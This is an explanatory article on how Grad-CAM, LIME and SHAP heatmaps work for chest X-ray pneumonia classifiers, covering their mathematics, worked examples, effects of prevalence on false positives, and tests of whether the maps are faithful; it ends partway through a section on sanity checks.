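# Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP explanations for chest X-ray pneumonia classifiers: agreement with clinicians and effects on false positives

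## Why are heatmaps shown beside pneumonia predictions?

A pneumonia classifier is a neural network trained to give a chest radiograph a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of pneumonia. The score comes with no explanation, so developers often show a heatmap beside it, which is a copy of the radiograph with warm colours over the areas that supposedly drove the prediction. The usual methods for making one are Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. Grad-CAM uses signals from the network's last layers, LIME uses changes in the score when patches of the image are removed, and SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. All three are post-hoc explanations, meaning they are produced after training for a network that wasn't designed to be explainable.

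### What pneumonia looks like on a radiograph

Pneumonia is an acute infection of the lower airways and air sacs of the lungs. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia* (Zhu, Bak and Gao, 2026) cites a World Health Organization figure of more than 2.5 million deaths a year. Healthy lung looks dark on the film because it is mostly air, which lets X-rays through. Areas where fluid and inflammatory cells fill the air sacs look pale. Radiologists call a dense pale area a consolidation and a fainter, patchier one an infiltrate. They may also see an effusion, or fluid in the space around the lung.

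None of these signs is unique to pneumonia. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis* (Sruthy and Navamani, 2026), a systematic review of 76 studies, reports that consolidation has other causes. Zhu and colleagues list chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs, often from a failing heart) as hard to tell from pneumonia on an X-ray. Doctors use symptoms, vital signs and laboratory tests to help distinguish them.

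In *CheXNet*, the paper that introduced the best-known early classifier, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) ran a small experiment on how well pneumonia can be identified from the image alone. Four Stanford radiologists labelled 420 frontal radiographs with no information about the patients. The researchers then calculated an F1 score for each radiologist by comparing their pneumonia labels with those of the other three and of the network. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is the harmonic mean of the share of a reader's pneumonia calls that the comparison label confirms and the share of labelled pneumonias that the reader finds. The radiologists scored between 0.356 and 0.442, which is poor agreement for specialists with up to 28 years of experience. The lack of patient histories put them at a disadvantage, because a history of fever and cough can turn a vague "infiltration" into a diagnosis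 of pneumonia. Up to 15% of accurate diagnoses also need a side view, which nobody in the experiment had.

### From image to score, and from score to flag

CheXNet shrinks each radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through 121 layers of computation. In networks of this kind the early layers respond to edges and textures and the deeper ones to more intricate patterns. The last step squeezes the result into a score p between 0 and 1. During training, the developers compare p with the label y (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none) and compute a penalty:

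L = −w₊ · y · log p − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

A confident wrong score receives a large penalty, and training adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the total penalty. The factor w₊ is the share of training films without pneumonia, and w₋ is the share with it. Since pneumonia is rare in the training set, each pneumonia film counts for more, so that the two groups have equal total weight.

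This makes the network learn as if half of all films showed pneumonia, so its scores can mislead anyone who reads them as probabilities. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated for that split, a score of 0.9 would mean only about a 32% chance of pneumonia in a group of patients where 5% have it.

Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which the model flags pneumonia as present. A lower threshold catches more cases of pneumonia but also raises more false alarms. CheXNeXt, the 2018 successor to CheXNet, used the threshold for each finding that gave the highest F1 score on a separate set of X-rays. It is unusual for a study to report this. Of the six chest X-ray studies in Zhu and colleagues' table of diagnostic models, five give no details of the threshold.

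A flag counts as a false positive when the finding is absent according to the reference standard, the label treated as the truth. Whether a flag is false can therefore depend on the choice of standard. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* (2020) includes a radiograph that a classifier scored 0.904 for "abnormal". The written report noted no sign of infection, but four radiologists who looked at the film split two against two. The flag looks false if the report is the standard but has no clear status if the panel is.

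### How often a flag is right

Sensitivity is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of patients without pneumonia whom it leaves unflagged. A doctor looking at a flag needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are right. It depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have pneumonia in the first place. Take 1,000 radiographs and a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

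| | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Radiographs with pneumonia | 50 | 300 |
| True positives (80% of these) | 40 | 240 |
| Radiographs without pneumonia | 950 | 700 |
| False positives (10% of these) | 95 | 70 |
| All flags | 135 | 310 |
| Positive predictive value | about 30% | about 77% |

Both columns show the same classifier. Seven in ten of its flags are false where few patients have pneumonia, compared with fewer than one in four on a ward full of patients with fever and a cough.

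Bacterial pneumonia calls for immediate antibiotics, as Medical Xpress (2018) explained when reporting on a classifier for children's radiographs, so a doctor who believes a false positive has reason to act fast. The patient then takes a drug that does no good and may do harm, and a CT scan or hospital referral may follow. Worse, the false positive can end the search for the real cause. If a patient's pale lung bases come from heart failure, each day on antibiotics delays treatment for the heart. Missing a real pneumonia can be fatal, however, which gives developers a reason to accept many false positives in exchange for high sensitivity.

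### How heatmaps came in

CheXNet was trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal radiographs from 30,805 patients, with labels that software had extracted from the radiology reports. On 420 test radiographs, the network reached an F1 score of 0.435, compared with the radiologists' average of 0.387 (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.005 to 0.084). Stanford announced the result under a stronger headline, in Kubota's *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (2017). But the experiment had no independent ground truth, so the scores show only that the network agreed with the radiologists slightly more than the radiologists agreed with one another and with the network.

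Rajpurkar and colleagues printed class activation maps beside the scores. Class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, adds up the patterns from the network's final layer, each weighted by its contribution to the finding, and enlarges the result to overlay the radiograph. The paper includes six of these maps as illustrations, with captions by a radiologist. All six show correct predictions, and the paper reports no measurements of the maps themselves.

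Three months later, Kermany and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Medical Diagnoses and Treatable Diseases by Image-Based Deep Learning*, named reliability and interpretability as obstacles to decision support in medical imaging. They mainly studied retinal scans, but they also released chest radiographs of children aged one to five from the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center in China. These became the field's standard dataset, usually counted as 5,856 images, with 4,273 showing pneumonia and 1,583 normal. At least six of the nine chest X-ray studies that Sruthy and Navamani list as representative appear to use it, under several names.

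The original network achieved an area under the curve of 0.968 on the Guangzhou images, meaning that a randomly chosen pneumonia film scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one almost 97% of the time. CheXNet achieved 0.768 for pneumonia on ChestX-ray14. Noisy labels may explain part of the gap, but the comparison group probably matters too. The films without pneumonia in ChestX-ray14 include enlarged hearts, collapsed lungs and oedema, whereas the Guangzhou comparison films show normal chests. Training only on the Guangzhou films therefore leaves out the conditions most likely to cause false positives in an adult hospital.

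Rajaraman, Candemir and colleagues (2018) studied heatmaps themselves in *Visualization and Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Network Predictions in Detecting Pneumonia*, whereas earlier work had used them as illustrations. Working at the US National Library of Medicine, they trained several networks on the Guangzhou films. The best network distinguished pneumonia from normal with 96.2% accuracy and bacterial from viral pneumonia with 93.6%. They also cropped the films to the lungs, because a network could otherwise learn irrelevant features from the rest of the image. They then applied class activation maps, Grad-CAM and LIME to the predictions, along with their own method, which averages the maps of all the films in a class to show which regions the network usually relies on.

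### The pneumonia paper of 2025 and 2026

Many later papers use this method with newer networks. *Explainable Deep Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-Ray Images* (Khadidos, Nanyonga and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example. It used the Guangzhou images to retrain two networks already trained on a large general image collection. Two physicians had labelled the Guangzhou images, and a third had settled disagreements. EfficientNet-B0 reached an accuracy of 84.6%, and DenseNet121, the design behind CheXNet, reached 79.7%. Of the 390 pneumonias in the test set, EfficientNet-B0 caught 388 and DenseNet121 caught 389. They also flagged 94 and 126 of the 234 normal films as pneumonia, for specificities of 60% and 46%.

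About 80% of the better network's pneumonia predictions were still correct because pneumonia made up well over half of the test set. At a prevalence of 5%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 12% would be correct.

Khadidos and colleagues then show Grad-CAM and LIME pictures for "representative" test cases. They find that the coloured areas on correctly classified pneumonia films match visible infiltrates, and they conclude that the pictures support the reliability of the predictions. They do not report measuring the match, and they discuss no heatmap from the 94 or 126 false alarms, where a doctor would most want one. They acknowledge that such explanations may vary with the method's settings. *Beyond the human eye*, an August 2026 article on pneumonia in infants, describes heatmaps as ensuring transparency for radiologists, without a similar caveat.

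Recent reviews suggest that this case is not unusual. Sruthy and Navamani reviewed 76 studies from 2023 to 2026 and found that researchers had judged most explanation methods only qualitatively, by looking at the pictures. They write that this makes it hard to tell whether explanations that seem reasonable reflect what influenced the prediction. Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in healthcare*, reviewed 36 studies from across medicine, ten of them on imaging. SHAP appeared in about 21 of the 36, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11, with Grad-CAM dominant in imaging. One of the imaging studies trained networks on 21,000 chest X-rays to distinguish normal films, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. It presented its Grad-CAM maps as an aid to understanding but reported no metric for them. None of the 36 studies reported external validation, which tests a model on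 data from an independent source.

Neither review gives the percentage of heatmaps that nobody tested, and the second covers few imaging papers, so the exact share is unknown. Sruthy and Navamani describe a better effort, a pneumonia classifier called HybridCATNet. Its developers tried it on outside datasets without retraining and combined Grad-CAM and SHAP with an estimate of the network's uncertainty. These steps test the classifier and its confidence, but not whether the heatmap correctly shows what the classifier relied on.

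### What a heatmap is for

Part of the trouble is that people use the same heatmap for different purposes. Developers use heatmaps to find faults, and Rajaraman and colleagues mention tuning a network and tracing the reasons for its failures among the uses of visualization. Even an odd-looking heatmap can help developers. If it highlights a hospital's marker in the corner of the film, the network may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease itself.

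A doctor reading a flagged radiograph wants to know whether to believe that particular flag. A heatmap can help her only if it looks different when the flag is false and she can see the difference in the time she has. This is a much stricter requirement than giving a general impression of where the network finds its evidence.

Heatmaps can also reassure a hospital's purchasing committee or remind a trainee where to look. A patch of colour over the right lower lobe can do either, even if the network did not use that lobe in its prediction.

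Debugging requires a faithful explanation, meaning one that accurately reflects what the model used to make its prediction. Persuasion can succeed with a plausible explanation, meaning one that looks reasonable to a clinician, whether or not it is faithful. A radiologist can judge plausibility by looking at the picture, but testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the network, such as erasing the coloured area and checking whether the score falls.

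Suppose a classifier predicts pneumonia from an X-ray of a healthy chest, and the heatmap highlights the right lower lobe, a common site of pneumonia. This looks plausible, but if the score came from a marker at the edge of the film, the heatmap is unfaithful and hides the classifier's reliance on the marker. The heatmap would be faithful if the score came from a harmless overlap of ribs and blood vessels in that lobe, but it would look just as convincing, and the prediction would still be a false positive.

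## How do Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP turn a prediction into a picture?

Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP all produce attributions, which are numbers for each pixel or region that the heatmap shows as colours. A red patch over the right lower lobe means something different under each method. Grad-CAM combines numbers that the network computed while calculating its score, whereas LIME and SHAP run the network again on altered copies of the radiograph.

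### Class activation maps

Class activation mapping is the easiest method to start with, because Grad-CAM differs from it in only one step on many pneumonia classifiers. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid corresponds to one visual pattern the network learned in training, and the number in each cell measures how strongly that pattern appears around that part of the image. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 on radiographs of 320 by 320 pixels. Its last convolutional layer produces 1,024 feature maps, each 10 by 10 cells at that image size.

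The network turns the grids into a score in two steps. It averages each grid over its cells (global average pooling) and then takes a weighted sum of the averages:

z = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/HW) · Σᵤᵥ Aₖ(u,v)

Here Aₖ(u,v) is the value of feature map k in row u and column v, H and W are the height and width of the grid, wₖ is the weight of map k for pneumonia, and b is a constant called the bias. The raw score z can be any number, and the network's last step converts it into the score p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

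Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, pointed out that these additions can happen in either order. The network averages over the cells first and weights the maps afterwards. Weighting the maps first leaves a single grid, the class activation map:

M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(u,v)

Adding up all the cells of this grid and comparing the result with the formula for z gives

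Σᵤᵥ M(u,v) = HW(z − b)

So the map shows exactly the evidence in the raw score, apart from the bias, by its location on the X-ray. This limits how much the map can add to the score as a warning of errors. It also makes the map unusually faithful to the model for a heatmap, since everything the feature maps contribute to the score appears somewhere on the grid.

### Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping needs a network that ends in global average pooling and one weighted sum. Some older designs, such as VGG, have several further layers between the last feature maps and the score, so there is no single weight per map to read off. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the missing weight with a gradient, which is the rate at which the raw score changes when one number inside the network increases slightly. The procedure has five steps:

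1. Run the radiograph through the network and keep the last feature maps and the raw score z.
2. Work backwards from z to find its gradient with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over each map to get its weight: αₖ = (1/HW) · Σᵤᵥ ∂z/∂Aₖ(u,v).
4. Add up the weighted maps and set negative cells to zero: L(u,v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(u,v)).
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the radiograph by smooth interpolation, colour it and lay it over the film.

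In a network like DenseNet-121, raising one cell of map k by one unit raises the average of that map by 1/HW, which raises z by wₖ/HW. This gradient is the same for every cell, so the averaging in step 3 leaves it unchanged and αₖ = wₖ/HW. Grad-CAM is therefore the class activation map with its negative cells set to zero, divided by HW. The division has no effect once the software rescales the colours. Chapagai and colleagues compared the two calculations on eight radiographs, and they agreed to within 0.0000153, against a peak value of 31.25.

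The equality does not hold for networks with more layers after the feature maps. In these networks, the gradient differs from cell to cell and describes only the effect of small changes, so αₖ is an approximation and the cells no longer add up to the score.

A small invented case shows the effect of step 4. Take two feature maps on a 2 by 2 grid, written row by row:

A₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 2]]

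Suppose that A₁ responds to hazy shadowing and has a weight of 0.5, while A₂ responds to a pattern more common in films without pneumonia and has a weight of −0.25. The class activation map is

M = [[2, 0], [−0.5, −0.5]]

The map's cells add up to 1, which equals the number of cells times z − b. Each feature map averages 1, so z − b = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and 4 × 0.25 = 1. Grad-CAM keeps the 2 in the top left corner and blanks the two cells below, which hold the evidence against pneumonia.

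Now change only the weight of A₂ and set the bias to zero:

| Weight of A₂ | Raw score z | Score p | Grad-CAM picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | top left corner only |
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | top left corner only |
| −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.44 | top left corner only |

At a threshold of 0.5, the first two networks would flag pneumonia and the third would not, yet the picture is the same on all three films.

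Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they worked mainly with photographs of everyday things, where a negative cell probably belongs to another object, such as a cat when the heatmap is meant to locate a dog. When they kept the negative values, the share of photographs in which the heatmap failed to locate the named object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a good argument for dropping them when the aim is to locate an object. It applies less well to a chest X-ray, where the negative cells may cover clear lung or signs of another disease, and a doctor who suspects a false positive would want to see them. *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues, 2024) gives a Grad-CAM formula without the step that removes negative values, so a reader cannot tell from the formula whether the paper's heatmaps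 include them.

The heatmap is also coarse. In a 10 by 10 grid over a 320-pixel image, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is 3.5 cm across on a film 35 cm wide. At CheXNet's input size of 224 pixels, the grid is 7 by 7 and each cell is 5 cm across. Smooth interpolation hides this, so the edge of a red area may seem to follow the border of a lobe even though the software has only estimated it from a few values. Each cell's value also depends on a much wider part of the film than the cell covers, because every earlier layer mixes neighbouring values. A high value in a lower-lung cell can therefore come partly from something outside that cell.

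A finer grid helps somewhat. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from GoogLeNet, a network for photographs, so that its final grid grew from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. The share of photographs where none of the network's five best guesses had a correctly placed box fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, though the network became slightly worse at naming the objects. Taking the map from an earlier layer of an unchanged network also gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from progressively earlier layers located objects less well, because those layers respond to local detail such as edges.

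Software usually scales the colours of each heatmap so that its highest value is bright red. A film that barely passes the threshold can therefore look as vivid as one with overwhelming evidence, so the reader has to judge the strength of the evidence from the classifier's score.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to work with any classifier. LIME only needs to submit images and read the scores, so it doesn't require access to the classifier's inner layers.

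The software first divides the radiograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar brightness. It then makes many copies of the film, each with a random selection of patches painted over, and records the classifier's score for each copy. Finally it fits a simple linear formula that predicts the score from the list of patches still in place. The coefficient of a patch is its attribution. In symbols, LIME chooses the coefficients β that minimize

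Σᵢ πᵢ · (f(xᵢ) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ sᵢⱼ)² + penalty

where f(xᵢ) is the score of copy i, sᵢⱼ is 1 if copy i still has patch j and 0 if not, and πᵢ is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. The penalty discourages large coefficients.

The standard software fills in the rest. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, list its defaults: an algorithm called quickshift draws the patches, each patch has an even chance of removal, the average colour of a patch replaces it, and the fit uses 1,000 copies. The weight of a copy is

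π = exp(−d²/(2ν²)), with d = 1 − √(share of patches kept) and ν = 0.25

These defaults make LIME's explanations only loosely local. If a radiograph has 100 patches, nearly every random copy has lost between 35 and 65 of them. A copy missing 35 gets a weight of about 0.74, and one missing 65 gets about 0.26. A copy missing only one would get a weight close to 1, but the software will almost never draw one. The attributions therefore describe how the classifier behaves on films with about half of the chest painted over. The original procedure of Ribeiro and colleagues also drew the number of remaining patches at random, which produced at least some nearly complete images.

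The picture usually shows the patches with the highest positive coefficients, often five of them. Ihongbe and colleagues produced such pictures for pneumonia films from the Guangzhou collection, with grey over the less important regions. The fixed number can mislead, because a film whose score depends on one patch and a film whose score depends on 20 can both show five patches. Patches that lower the score do not appear unless the developer turns them on.

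The way LIME divides an image into patches can make the decisive area look unimportant. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed an artificial classifier that gives a score of 1 only when a whole shape is visible. If the shape lies inside one patch, that patch gets a coefficient of about 1. If the boundaries cut the shape into p patches, each gets about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, which is 1/2 for two patches and 1/8 for four, even though the classifier and the image are the same.

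LIME's explanations of real images also depend on how the patches are drawn. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared four ways of drawing patches on biological images and found that the regions LIME selected varied strongly. Quickshift, the default, gave the poorest match with the areas a person had marked. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which lets users draw the patches themselves, reports that automatic division favours sharp boundaries and suffers from image noise. Pneumonia is hard for such an algorithm to outline because an infiltrate often fades gradually into healthy lung, while the ribs and heart have much sharper edges.

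The presence or absence of patches cannot explain a prediction based on a property of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A pneumonia classifier that responds to the overall contrast of films from a portable machine would pose the same problem. The linear formula may also fit badly when the effect of one patch depends on others. However, LIME can measure how well its formula predicted the scores of the altered copies, and its designers suggested showing the user that figure.

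### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the change in the classifier's score among regions or single pixels of the radiograph.

Suppose that the software starts with an empty film and puts the regions back one at a time in random order. Each region gets credit for the change in score when it arrives. The credit depends on which regions came earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders:

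φᵢ = Σₛ [|S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of regions, S runs over every group of regions that excludes region i, and v(S) is the score when only the regions in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the regions in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee argue for this rule from three requirements. The attributions must add up to the change in score between the empty film and the full one. A region that is absent must get zero. If the classifier changes so that a region contributes the same or more in every combination, that region's attribution must not fall. Among methods that give each region one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy all three requirements.

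The theorem takes v(S) as given, but a classifier has no way to leave a region out of its input. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average score over all images that share the visible regions. Nobody can compute this average for a radiograph, because it would require every plausible chest image that matches the visible part. They offer two simplifications. The first fills the gaps from other images as if regions were independent of one another, and the second assumes that the classifier is linear and fills the gaps with average values. Neighbouring pixels on a radiograph are far from independent, and deep networks are not linear. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) distinguishes several versions of the method, including one that uses a single fixed replacement image (a baseline) and one that averages over randomly drawn baselines. These versions can give different numbers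 for the same prediction, so labelling a heatmap "SHAP" does not identify which version produced it.

The number of combinations is a more immediate obstacle. A 320 by 320 film has 102,400 pixels, and even dividing it into 100 regions leaves about 10³⁰ combinations. Software for images therefore takes one of several shortcuts.

Kernel SHAP keeps LIME's procedure of masked copies and a linear fit but changes the weights. A copy with k of M regions present gets the weight (M − 1)/(C(M,k) · k · (M − k)), where C(M,k) is the number of ways to choose k regions. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full film, which forces the fit to match both scores exactly. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats LIME and Kernel SHAP as two cases of one general procedure for fitting a simple function to a complicated one, but they differ a great deal in practice. With 100 regions, the copies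 missing exactly one region have about 25 times the total weight of those missing exactly half, whereas default LIME draws almost all its copies with about half the regions missing.

Another shortcut is partition SHAP, in which the SHAP software can group an image's pixels into rectangles, hide whole groups and divide the credit among smaller and smaller groups. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) uses the software's image masker because there are too many subsets of pixels for an accurate estimate.

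Expected gradients avoids hiding anything. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced it as an extension of an older method, integrated gradients. The software picks a baseline film x′ at random from a background set, blends it with the patient's film x in a random proportion α, and computes the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel of the blend. The attribution of pixel i is the average over many such draws:

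φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

The first factor is the difference in brightness between the patient's pixel and the baseline's, and the second is how sensitive the score is to that pixel. With enough draws, the attributions add up to the patient's score minus the average score of the background radiographs. Chapagai and colleagues used 50 background radiographs and 100 draws for each explanation. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes GradientSHAP, a closely related method that adds random noise to the image. According to the paper, GradientSHAP assumes, among other things, that pixels are independent and that the response is roughly linear between baseline and image.

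A SHAP map made this way gives every pixel a positive or negative value. Such detailed maps can look more precise than they are. Erion and colleagues note that pixel-level maps can be noisy and tend to highlight background pixels that seem unimportant.

### One film, two answers

The difference between LIME and SHAP is clearest on a case small enough to do by hand. Imagine a radiograph with two regions that matter, A in the right lung and B in the left. The classifier gives these scores:

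| Regions present | Score | LIME weight in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1 |

Region A adds 0.4 when it comes first and 0.7 when B is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. Region B adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.4 when A is already there, for an average of 0.25. The two values add up to 0.8, which is the rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

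LIME fits a formula of the form β₀ + βₐ · A + β_B · B to the four scores. With these weights, the coefficient of A is the weighted average score with A minus the weighted average score without it:

βₐ = (0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.9)/1.5 − (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2)/0.75 = 0.767 − 0.167 = 0.6

The same calculation for B gives 0.3. The values total 0.9, more than the rise they should add up to. The fitted constant β₀ is about −0.03, an impossible score for an empty film, and the formula predicts 0.87 for the full film instead of 0.9.

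The gap comes from the interaction between A and B. Separately they add 0.4 and 0.1, but together they add 0.8, so 0.3 comes from the combination. The Shapley rule gives each region half of this 0.3, because each is added second in half of the orders. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, in which the other region is usually present. The comparison with the other region present therefore counts twice as much as the comparison with it absent, and each region gets two thirds of the 0.3. These two shares total 0.4, which is 0.1 more than the combination adds.

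If all four copies had equal weight, LIME would also give 0.55 and 0.25. The two methods don't generally agree when there are more than two regions. In the earlier example of a shape cut into four patches, LIME gives each patch about 1/8, while the Shapley rule gives each 1/4 so that the Shapley values add up to the full score.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early account of the link between the two methods, reports that the choice of weights strongly affects how a linear fit distributes such combined effects. Lundberg and Lee regard LIME's weights as a rule of thumb and the Shapley weights as the principled choice. There is a strong case for attributions that add up correctly if someone wants to read them as shares of the score. A radiologist who wants to know how much the score would fall if region A alone were clear needs a different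 number, which on this film is 0.7 (the drop from 0.9 to 0.2). Neither method gives this number.

Region A would be brighter in both pictures, so a reader might never notice the disagreement. But when 100 regions have similar importance, small differences in credit can change which five patches appear.

### What goes where the lung was

Every score in that example except the last depends on what the software uses to replace a hidden region. The usual replacements do little harm in a photograph, but they have medical meanings on a radiograph.

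Air appears black on an X-ray, so a hard-edged black patch in the middle of a lung looks unlike any anatomy, and the closest real finding would be a pocket of air with no lung tissue in it. An even grey patch over healthy lung resembles a consolidation, so hiding the lung this way may add a sign of pneumonia to the film. The network was not trained on such images, and there is no reason to expect its scores on them to be sensible. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) makes the general point that LIME's greyed-out samples are unrealistic.

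The choice of fill can change the explanation even if the patient, the classifier and the full score of 0.9 stay the same as in the example above. If the fill is a grey that looks like disease, the score might be 0.6 with both regions hidden and 0.7 with only one visible. The Shapley values would then fall from 0.55 and 0.25 to 0.15 each. Region A would no longer stand out, and 0.6 of the 0.9 would be attributed to neither region.

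LIME's default fill, the average colour of each patch, leaves a less obvious hole, but Garreau and Mardaoui show that an important patch can get an attribution near zero when the fill closely resembles the original. A consolidation can be so even that replacing part of it with its own average changes almost nothing, so the default could miss the most typical sign of pneumonia. Chapagai and colleagues replaced the hidden patches with zero instead. Zero can represent different shades, because many programs shift the pixel values before the network receives them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, for example, zero is the average of the data and the darkest value is a separate baseline.

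Gradient-based SHAP has a related problem with its baseline. If the baseline is a black image, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel, so black areas can never appear important, as Erion and colleagues warn. On a chest film, this would rule out dark lung as evidence, while bones and the heart would get the largest factors. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) also finds that a constant baseline biases the attributions for images, and recommends averaging over several baselines.

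Using real radiographs as baselines solves the problem of black pixels, but the blended images are still unrealistic. An equal mixture of two patients' films shows two sets of ribs and two hearts. The map's meaning also depends on the background set, because the map divides up the difference between the patient's score and the average score for the background films. Those films may come from healthy patients or from a general hospital sample that includes some patients with pneumonia. Pixels can also receive credit for differences in brightness between the patient's film and the background films, or for the patient standing slightly to one side.

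A generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, could fill the removed region with plausible tissue. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* tries this on general images by replacing LIME's grey fill with a synthetic one and keeping the rest of the method unchanged. For a pneumonia X-ray, the generated region would have to show healthy lung that fits the patient's ribs and heart. The attributions would then also depend on the generative model, whose mistakes would be hard to distinguish from the classifier's.

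### Cost, detail and repeatability

The table compares the three methods on a DenseNet-121 with 320-pixel films, using the settings of Chapagai and colleagues.

| | Grad-CAM | LIME | SHAP (expected gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for one map | One forward pass and part of a backward pass | 1,000 forward passes | 100 forward and backward passes |
| Smallest unit | A cell of 32 by 32 pixels | A superpixel | A pixel |
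| Result of a second run | The same | Slightly different | Slightly different |
| Evidence against the finding | Set to zero | Available, often not shown | Available, sometimes not shown |
| Main settings | Layer | Patches, fill, number of copies, weights, number of patches shown | Background films, number of draws |

Grad-CAM needs by far the least computation. On this network the weights are already known, so one forward pass is enough to produce the maps for all 14 findings. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network with LIME. Hardware has improved since then, but Chapagai and colleagues still restricted LIME and SHAP to at most 500 radiographs per hospital because of the computation required. Kernel SHAP on single pixels can require much more. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for each explanation of a small handwritten-digit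 image.

Because LIME and SHAP use random sampling, they can give a different map for the same film on a second run. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients stabilise as the number of copies grows, but the number their guarantee requires rises with the seventh power of the number of patches. Going from 50 patches to 100 multiplies it by 128. Such guarantees tend to be pessimistic, and far fewer copies may be enough in practice. A developer can check by repeating the explanation with different random seeds. Fixing the seed only reproduces the same chance result. Ihongbe and colleagues left SHAP out of their comparison because its maps seemed less stable and accurate than those of the other two methods in initial experiments. SHAP covers several algorithms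 and many possible baselines, so this finding may not hold for other set-ups.

Grad-CAM has no random step, so it produces the same map each time. This repeatability doesn't prove the map is accurate, because a poor approximation would be just as repeatable.

Vision transformers, a newer type of network, make Grad-CAM harder to apply. Chapagai and colleagues' transformer cuts a 320-pixel film into 400 square patches and describes each with 768 numbers. Attention layers then exchange information among the patches, and the network computes its score from an extra set of numbers, the class token, which gathers information from all the patches. The score does not come from an average over a grid, so the sum identity does not apply. The developer must also choose where in the network to compute the map. After the last attention layer, the patch numbers no longer affect the score, so their gradients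 are zero. Chapagai and colleagues therefore used the numbers entering that layer.

By then each patch contains information from the rest of the film, so its position may indicate little about where the evidence came from. The transformer's 20 by 20 grid was finer than DenseNet-121's, but its Grad-CAM maps were much less specific, with attribution spread almost evenly between the chest and the rest of the image. LIME needs only the model's scores, and expected gradients needs only the gradients at the input, so both work on a transformer without modification. The researchers used these two methods as their reference for the transformer and did not test attribution methods designed for transformers.

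## Do the pictures show what the classifier actually used?

Networks leave no readable record of how they reach a score, so researchers test indirectly whether a heatmap shows what the network used. They change something that should matter, such as the network's weights or the X-ray's pixels, and check whether the heatmap or the score changes as expected. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another.

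### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known test, which replaces a network's weights with random numbers. This erases everything the network has learned, so a heatmap that explains its predictions should change a great deal. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot have depended on what the network learned.

The researchers randomized the weights in stages, from the layer nearest the score back towards the image, and drew a new heatmap after each stage. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network cannot have learned a real link between images and labels. They point out that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it explained nothing about how the scans relate to the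 diagnoses.

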